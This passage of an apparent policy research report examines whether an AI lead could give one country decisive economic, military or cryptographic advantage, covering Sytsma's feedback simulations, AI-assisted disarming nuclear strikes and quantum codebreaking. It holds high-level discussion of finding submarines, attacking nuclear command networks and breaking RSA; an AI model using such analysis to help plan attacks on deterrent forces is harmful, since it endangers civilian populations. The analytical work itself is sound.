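Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
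|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast a technology lead shrinks through copying (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
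| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to a hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| η | Productivity of a unit of AI labour compared with human labour | 1 to 16 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |
| δ | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

In the model, better technology makes it worthwhile to use AI in more of the economy (ρ), and the experience of using it improves the technology (β). Both raise income, some of which goes into more hardware (μ). But imitation and the follower's own investment shrink the leads (the negative values of λ). With a λ of −0.14, for example, a lead would halve in about five years without reinforcement.

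Sytsma ran the model with fast and slow investment. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and AI has given it twice as much effective labour per person. If investment responds at once, the leader's income is four times the follower's. If investment responds slowly, the leader's income starts at about 2.6 times the follower's and approaches four times as the leader builds capital. Slow investment gives the follower time to respond, but it doesn't stop technology and deployment from driving each other upwards if they are already doing so.

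### When the gap grows

After the head start has faded, the gap grows or closes depending on the remaining numbers. The easiest case to follow is the one in which hardware is slack, meaning that it doesn't limit how much AI the leader can use. If λx is negative, the gap grows when

βρ > λxλz

The left side measures how strongly use improves the technology and better technology, in turn, increases use. The right side measures how strongly the two leads are worn down. If λx is positive, the right side is negative and the condition always holds, because the technology lead feeds itself.

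When hardware is binding, meaning that it does limit use, the loop has to pass through income and investment. The gap then grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A leader can meet this condition by spending its extra income on chips faster than the follower can catch up. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and Dan Wang describes a similar loop from revenue to chips.

Sytsma's "stable gap" example shows how much depends on hardware. In it, leads in technology, deployment and hardware each erode at 15 per cent a year, so all three λs are −0.15. He sets β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05.

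When hardware is slack, the gap grows because βρ, at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, is larger than λxλz, at 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. When hardware is binding, the gap closes because βμ, at 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, is smaller than λx(λh + μ), at −0.15 × −0.10 = 0.015.

A shortage of chips therefore helps the follower slightly in this example. The equations imply that the gap would eventually halve only about every 32 years, so a government would hardly see it closing after a decade or two. The result is also sensitive to μ, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.065 would make the gap grow again.

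Nobody knows the true value of μ. Sytsma chose its range to represent spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure. He estimates that cloud infrastructure accounted for about 0.4 per cent of world output in late 2025, so even a μ of 0.05 represents a large mobilisation.

Sytsma also treats hardware as a binding constraint whenever the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. In reality, both sides could be short of chips at once, or neither could be, so the follower can't tell which condition applies just by asking whether chips are scarce.

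### What the simulations found

Because many of the numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed each run for 20 years.

The gap was on course to close in about 20 per cent of the runs. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware in one year, that would equal ten years of the follower's income.

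The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap closed, but it did affect how far the gap grew. When investment was fast, the gap reached 100-fold in 46 per cent of runs with a 3-month head start and in 62 per cent with a 24-month one. In Sytsma's model, whether a loss is recoverable depends on the strength of copying and feedback, so his results give little support to the idea that a slightly longer lead makes a recoverable loss unrecoverable.

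AI progress was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years for these runs, with the fastest taking three. The other 82 runs took about 14 and a half years. The hardware moat drove the gap in 80 of them. Only two depended purely on the loop between use and better technology, because a leader that expands its use of AI quickly tends to run short of hardware.

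These 82 runs show that a country doesn't need self-improving AI to pull far ahead, but they make up only 2 per cent of the total. Sytsma adds in the summary that China, with its record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, could gain an advantage this way without having the best models. The "leader" in his equations could therefore be a country other than the United States.

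### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Half the runs reached a 100-fold gap, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not a forecast. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and about 62 per cent of that range is above zero. AI progress was therefore self-reinforcing by assumption in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. In more than half of those other runs, the gap was on course to close.

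Someone who keeps the rest of Sytsma's assumptions but gives self-reinforcing progress a 20 per cent chance should therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20 per cent of cases. With a 10 per cent chance, they should expect it in about 13 per cent of cases.

The best evidence for a positive λx comes from studies of whether AI could speed up its own development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas, but AI that does research can supply more labour as it improves. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1.

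The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many things could prevent runaway progress. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. If experiments also need more compute as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce runaway progress. They judge that the gains from automation were not yet large enough to start it, though newer systems were probably getting close.

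An *r* above 1 would also not be enough to make λx positive. It would show that progress speeds up within a lab, while λx describes the difference between two blocs. If both sides automate their research, or if the leader's discoveries spread, AI can improve very quickly without the leader gaining ground. METR's study of Anthropic covers only one side, so it doesn't show whether λx is positive.

These studies come from a small circle of researchers. Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek both helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues and the study of innovation feedback, and Korinek reviewed Sytsma's report before publication. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same findings from unconnected teams would be.

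Sytsma explains how he chose 0.50 as the highest value of λx. He assumed that only the leader automates its research, which makes its software improve four times as fast as before. He then supposed that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Software was already improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, so the calculation is

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

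which he rounded down to 0.50.

This calculation has a flaw that matters for the largest gaps. It gives the amount the leader adds to its technology gap each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when Δx is exactly 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. When Δx is 3, the model adds three times as much per year as the calculation supports, which accounts for some of the speed at which the simulated leader pulls away.

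Some of the runs labelled "divergent" produced only modest gaps after 20 years. About 28 per cent of the 4,000 runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. Two countries that started level would reach that gap if one grew about 1.3 percentage points faster each year. The gap might become enormous later, but over 20 years a change of policy or technology could easily outweigh a difference that small.

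Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that the gap could still grow. But while people still do much of the work, additional AI raises output by less, and every loop that depends on using AI is weaker. The model is therefore a better guide to a largely automated economy than to the next few years, when governments will make many of the decisions it might inform.

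### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma tested two policies a follower might use in response, applying them to the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, from the moment the leader's income passed five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to add hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader's AI spreads through other markets. Sytsma tried weak, medium and strong versions of each.

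| Strong version of the policy | 100-fold gaps averted with self-reinforcing progress | 100-fold gaps averted without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI progress was self-reinforcing, even strong denial usually failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented only about a quarter of these gaps. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial almost always worked, though this result comes from only about 80 runs.

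The low success rate partly reflects how small an effect Sytsma assumed the policy would have. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it makes λx negative only if the starting value is below 0.06. About 12 per cent of the range from 0 to 0.50 lies below that point, close to the 11.5 per cent of gaps that the policy averted. The weaker versions show a similar pattern. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research, or to spread its results, would have succeeded more often.

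The 92.8 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for a different reason. Denial here requires the follower to restrict the leader's access to chips, equipment and infrastructure when its own income is only a fifth of the leader's. This could succeed only if the follower, or a friendly country, controlled something the leader's industry could not replace. In most real export controls, the leader restricts the follower.

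Sytsma also leaves out allies and other countries, and he doesn't model trade in AI services. A follower that could buy good AI from the leader, or from a third country, might stay behind in technology while its income kept up with the leader's. Leaving out alliances could bias the results in either direction, since an ally might help the follower catch up or help the leader hold it back.

The report is inconsistent about whether a decisive economic advantage would be permanent. Sytsma writes at the start that once the feedback takes hold, "falling behind becomes essentially permanent", but in the conclusion he says the advantage need not last, because conditions can change and rivals can contest it. The second statement fits the model better. The model's equations keep every parameter fixed, so nothing in them stops a growing gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap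 widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size. That is plausible, since a follower far behind has more to copy, unless the leader can keep its technology to itself.

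## Testing whether a lead could become military dominance

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even a large AI lead would probably not let one country dominate a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. They used North Korea as an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have not persuaded it to give up its nuclear weapons, so being far richer than another country doesn't necessarily give a state power over it.

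The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

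This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove it, a leader would have to destroy the follower's weapons, cut them off from their commanders or intercept them in flight. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a leader could dominate the others with much less military capability unless an ally protects them.

### Wonder weapons

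RAND's Jim Mitre warned the US Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He gave the example of a hacking tool so good at finding weaknesses that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back through cyberspace.

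The victim of that attack would still have its nuclear missiles, so the attacker would not have achieved dominance. Mitre also told the senators that adopting a new technology has mattered more in military history than inventing it first. He presented the wonder weapon as a possibility to plan for and did not say how likely it was.

Other writers go much further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". It also quotes Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, assumes that the winner dominates the loser absolutely and that no second strike remains, so the model can't be used to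 test whether that would happen.

### How many weapons an attacker can afford to miss

Suppose a follower has 300 nuclear weapons and the leader can destroy each one with probability *p*. On average, 300 × (1 − *p*) weapons would survive. If each weapon's fate is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*^300.

If an attacker could destroy each of 300 weapons with 99 per cent reliability, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent reliability, that chance rises to 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker could fail against no more than about one weapon in 30,000.

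*Strategic Preemption* includes a formula for comparing such odds with the stakes. If π is the chance of complete success, *V* the value of winning and *D* the damage from retaliation, and the cost of preparing the attack is small, the attack breaks even when

V / D = (1 − π) / π

An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success would have to value winning about 19 times as much as avoiding the retaliation to justify attacking. With a 74 per cent chance, it would have to value winning only about a third as much, but it would still run a one-in-four risk that at least one weapon survived.

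These figures treat the fate of each of the 300 weapons as independent of the others, but one event can affect many weapons at once. If the follower's command network fails, surviving weapons may never receive an order to fire. Similarly, one software error or one type of decoy can mislead the attacker's whole tracking system. The table adds one of these shared failures at a time.

| Assumptions | Average number able to retaliate | Chance that none can |
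|---|---|---|
| 99% reliability, all independent | 3 | 5% |
| 99% reliability, plus a 50% chance that the follower's command network fails | 1.5 | 52% |
| 99.9% reliability, all independent | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% reliability, plus a 10% chance that the attacker's tracking fails completely | 30 | 67% |

In the second row, disabling the network helps the attacker far more than slightly better missiles would. In the last row, the attacker usually succeeds completely, but one time in ten it faces all 300 weapons. The attacker has no good way to measure the risk of a shared failure, because it can test a missile many times but can't rehearse the whole attack against the real target.

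Experts disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. But US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI lead that made a first strike more effective but still imperfect would therefore matter more to American planners than to most academics.

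### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol at the same moment and sink them all within minutes. If it missed one, up to 200 warheads could survive.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation describes how this might work. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow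 the submarines, because satellites would keep losing them.

The drones are a weak point in this plan. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the drones' limited size and power and the physics of underwater communication would make it hard to track submarines in real time. Covering the routes submarines take would also require better batteries and smaller electronics, which better AI software alone can't supply. The defender can broadcast recordings of submarine noise as decoys, jam the sensors or keep its submarines in waters it controls. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

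Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these trucks in satellite images, and armies already have many pictures to train it on. But Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds a truck must still pass on its location and get a weapon there before it moves. The defender can hide launchers under netting, build dummies and drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

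The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale's concern has some precedent, since the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well during parts of the Cold War, though never well enough to eliminate the Soviet deterrent.

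### Intercepting what survives

A leader with good missile defences would not need a perfect first strike. Suppose it destroyed 99 per cent of the 300 weapons on the ground and intercepted 90 per cent of the rest, again assuming that each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. Its chance of escaping retaliation would be 74 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without the defences. Attack and defence together are therefore more worrying than either alone.

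A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell real warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys, but most would be over the wrong part of the world at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors.

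Pimpale believes AI could make missile defenses affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by about ten times. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

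Pimpale's evidence from two rocket companies supports a smaller saving. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI made all that work free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. He thinks parts could become much cheaper, since engineering and testing account for most of the price of many parts.

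Rivals would also have time to respond while the system was being built. The forum essay calls the Trump administration's three-year estimate for its Golden Dome missile shield generous. In that time, a follower could build more missiles or choose a weapon that a missile shield doesn't stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

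### Attacking the chain of command

A cyberattack on the command network could be much faster to deploy than satellites or interceptors, and the victim might not notice it beforehand. But the attacker would have to get into several separate systems, stay hidden and disable them all at the right moment. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Breaking the codes that protect the network's messages might help, but it would not destroy any weapons.

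AI is quickly getting better at attacking computer networks. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in late 2026, the newest models took over simulated company networks that earlier models had failed to take over. The simulations had no active defenders, though, and a company network is a much easier target than a nuclear command system.

Governments can air-gap their most important systems, which means physically separating them from other networks. They can also use several independent channels, and use AI to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. An attacker can't safely test its software on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a copy, and it may not know enough about a secret system to build an accurate one.

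Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if its leadership was killed, although accounts differ on how it worked.

Fearon also notes that a cyberattack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Cyberattack is therefore most dangerous as part of a larger strike, when even an hour's delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. It is also the hardest route for outsiders to assess, since governments keep their weaknesses and defences secret.

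### Drones and conventional war

Large numbers of autonomous drones could help the leading nation defeat a country that has no nuclear weapons. AI might design an excellent drone in a day, but the nation would still need factories to build it in quantity, secure communications, and officers who had learned to use it. Fearon expects this learning to be slow because it requires thousands of decisions by people with different interests.

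Drones could threaten nuclear forces as well. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that autonomous weapons might quickly destroy command centres and nuclear weapons. Ukraine showed that part of this is possible when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields. Such an attack threatens bombers parked in the open but not submarines at sea.

Fearon guesses that advanced AI will favour the defender in a land war once both sides have it, because advancing troops have to expose themselves. If only one side has it, that side could make real gains before the other adapts. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States would still have its nuclear deterrent, but Taiwan could lose its independence. So a computing lead could decide the future of a smaller country without giving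 the leader dominance over its main rival.

### Weapons nobody has invented yet

Listing known weapons can't settle the argument, because a superintelligent AI might invent new ones. Fearon objects that if people may imagine any weapon, no policy can protect against it and there is little left to discuss. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict which of several plans a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

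These limits don't rule out enough weapons to support Fearon's conclusion. A new kind of sensor or a deadly engineered virus would not violate the laws of physics. But a weapon also has to disable the victim's deterrent, and possibly more than one, before anyone retaliates. Fearon thinks AI is more likely to spread the means of mass killing to terrorists and small states than to give one country a monopoly. That spread would endanger everyone, including the leader.

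Nobody can say how long an unknown weapon would take to field. A weapon made only of software might take days. A physical weapon would need materials, factories and tests, though advanced AI and robots could speed up all three.

### When the leader outpaces the defender

Most of the sceptics' argument depends on defenders having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast improvement in AI could change their conclusion. The test is whether a leader can turn progress into usable weapons faster than its rivals can adapt.

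Major military projects are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI exposed a flaw in such a submarine, the navy might need years to correct it. The attacker would also need years to build thousands of satellites or interceptors, and its rivals would see the buildup. But an improvement in software for analysing data the attacker already had could be fast and invisible. This is the most plausible way for a leader to gain a brief opening, though the leader would still need enough accurate weapons to act on what the software found.

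America's lead over China in 2026 is roughly four to nine months, much shorter than even an optimistic schedule for building a missile shield. China would probably have AI as good as the model that designed the shield well before anyone finished building it. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to extend its lead or use AI to shorten construction from years to months.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts very large effects from superintelligence but concludes that the United States probably still could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might protect it only for a while. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm. On this account, nuclear weapons protect a follower permanently only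 if it can also keep up in AI or get help from someone who can.

This competition could cause a war even if deterrence still works. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike may let junior officers launch missiles or rely more heavily on automatic warnings. Horowitz expects governments that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer such risks with AI. Frelinger and Mueller therefore recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (2026) that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances, whoever reaches AGI first.

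### Having dominance and using it

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, then order an unrehearsed attack with hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not launch such an attack when it alone had the atomic bomb.

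Pimpale thinks moral restraint could weaken as weapons become more accurate. Smaller warheads could destroy missile silos with little fallout, and he cites an estimate that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. If that estimate were right, some governments might find the attack easier to justify, though the lower death toll would not make them more certain of destroying every weapon.

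The leader might instead use its capability as a threat. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals could reshape the balance of power without attacking them. But its rivals would have to believe the threat, and demonstrating the capability could weaken it. If the leader revealed the positions of China's submarines, China would move them and look for the weakness that had exposed them.

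A more cautious leader could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. It might take a disputed island, then control of a shipping route, while using hidden cyberattacks to slow the follower's economy. This would be dangerous because neither side could know in advance which demand would lead to nuclear war. The strategy could still leave the follower much weaker, especially if it had no allies and its people could see that they were falling behind.

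### Keeping rivals down

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, applies Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" to a state that could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This describes a single successful attack. To keep the loser from ever recovering, the leader would also have to stop it from rebuilding.

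To turn its lead into military dominance, a country would have to find its rivals' hidden warheads and prevent the production of new ones. It would also have to watch laboratories for biological weapons and other substitutes, and data centres for AI that might design them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a country far enough ahead could use AI to interfere with its rivals' AI development while building an economic and then a military advantage. To make that advantage permanent, it would need continued access to their networks or the power to put inspectors in their factories, and it would have to be willing to use force whenever they resisted.

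The leading country would have to do the same to every other country capable of catching up, including its own allies, and future governments would have to continue the policy. AI could make the surveillance much cheaper than using human inspectors, but the leader would still have to punish those who broke the rules. Even after disarming its main rival, it might be unwilling to attack a friendly democracy for building a data centre.

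## Judging what the first country to break widely used codes gains

A country that could read its rivals' encrypted messages would learn their plans without destroying anything, and the rivals might never notice. If it could also forge their digital signatures, it could make their computers accept its own software as genuine. Both advantages would last only until the rivals changed their codes.

### How public-key cryptography works

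Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble messages. A shopper and an online shop have never met, so they have to agree on a key over a network where others may be listening. Public-key cryptography lets them do this. The shop has a public key, which anyone can see and use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which only the shop can use to decrypt it. Because this method is slow, computers mostly use it to agree on a shared key, then switch to a faster cipher such as AES.

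A digital signature works the other way round. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a file, and anyone can check it with the public key. Phones check signatures before installing updates. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including electronic passports, access to cloud servers and Bitcoin payments.

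In RSA, one of the two most common systems, the keys come from two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with an exponent, say 3, and the matching private exponent is 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use far longer numbers, with up to 617 digits in an RSA-2048 key, as Farkas (2026) explains in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. The best known attack on ordinary computers would take about 2^112 steps, according to Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. A computer taking a billion billion steps a second would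 need about 165 million years. The other common system, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different hard problem and gets similar security from much shorter keys.

### Two ways to break it

A large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, it can use the powers of 10 (10, 100, 1,000 and so on). Dividing each by 33 leaves the remainders 10, 1, 10, 1, which repeat every two steps. The remainder halfway through the pattern is 10. Its neighbour 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, and its other neighbour, 11, shares the factor 11. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can process many powers together in a way that reveals the pattern's length.

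A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. AES is much safer, because the best quantum attack on its weakest version would still need about 2^64 sequential steps.

New mathematics could also break a code, as it has several newer ones. In 2022, an attack that runs on an ordinary computer broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. The designers of another candidate, HAWK, withdrew it in July 2026 after a published attack made its secret keys much easier to recover. RSA and elliptic curves had survived decades of similar attempts, which was the main reason to trust them.

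A government trying to judge how far behind it is will find a mathematical break harder to foresee than one that uses a quantum computer. Building a quantum computer takes a laboratory, unusual parts and years of engineering. A few people or one AI system could develop a mathematical method, and its owner could copy it to thousands of ordinary machines.

### How close quantum computers are

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so fragile that engineers have to combine many physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that breaking RSA-2048 would take 1,399 logical qubits and just under 900,000 physical ones, or about 640 for each logical qubit.

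Estimates have fallen quickly. Gidney's figure was already about a twentieth of the one he helped produce in 2019, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Żarski and colleagues collected the first three estimates in the table. The others come from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026).

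| Year | Code | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 23,000 | 3.14 days |
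| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat qubits | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour |

The lowest figures depend on hardware that nobody has built at the required scale. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to almost eliminate one of the two main kinds of error, and Londe's estimate assumes that errors of this kind never occur. If one occurs in each qubit about once an hour, breaking RSA-2048 takes about 45,000 qubits.

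According to Żarski and colleagues, quantum computers had between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits by September 2026. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 neutral atoms in one array, but have done error-protected computing with only about 500. The smallest neutral-atom designs for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography need about 10,000 qubits.

Information on Chinese machines is older and less reliable. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Federici (2025) judged China close to parity with the United States in superconducting machines. China's Zuchongzhi-3 has 105 qubits, as many as Google's Willow. In October 2025, a Chinese 100-qubit neutral-atom machine went on sale. Few outsiders have confirmed China's results, and its machines rely heavily on imported parts. The Commission assumes that China hides its most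 advanced work.

No publicly known machine in either country can break these codes. The superconducting designs in the table are hundreds of times larger than today's machines and would be hard to hide, but as estimates of the required size fall, a secret programme has less scaling up to do.

### An advantage that depends on secrecy

During the Second World War, the German high command sent many of its most important messages through the Lorenz cipher machine. In August 1941, a German operator sent nearly the same long message twice with the same settings. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England used this mistake to work out the machine's design without ever seeing one. They still had to find new settings for each message, which took too long by hand. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built an electronic computer called Colossus to speed up the search. From early 1944, it read messages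 from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and tested possible settings for statistical signs that they were right.

Britain went to great lengths to hide its success. When a decoded message revealed a convoy, Britain often sent a plane for the enemy to see before attacking, so that the Germans would blame the plane. It was careful because a change to the German ciphers could cut off its access. In February 1942 the German navy, which did not know that Britain was reading its messages, added a fourth wheel to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines as a precaution. Bletchley then could not read most of the submarines' messages for about ten months.

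Changing a code doesn't always shut out an attacker. The Germans had changed many of the Lorenz wheel patterns monthly, but in the summer of 1944 they began changing the patterns every day. Bletchley kept up by building more Colossus machines and had ten by the end of the war. A change ends the attacker's advantage only if it defeats the attacker's method. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to do this by replacing the underlying mathematics. It runs on ordinary computers and uses problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with either a quantum or a conventional computer.

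Today's codebreakers have the same reason to be discreet. Reading a recorded message leaves no trace, but a forged software update gives the victim a file to examine, and anyone can see a theft of bitcoins on the public ledger. A government that wanted to keep using its method would therefore mostly read messages and save forgery for an emergency, such as the start of a war.

### What changing the codes cannot protect

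The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, says that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Switching to new codes doesn't protect the messages they have already collected. Old battle plans may no longer matter, and people can change stolen passwords, but a government can't change the design of a missile it has already built or the name of someone who spied for it.

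The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, changing the codes takes *y* years and someone can break the old codes in *z* years, then some secrets will come out too early whenever

x + y > z

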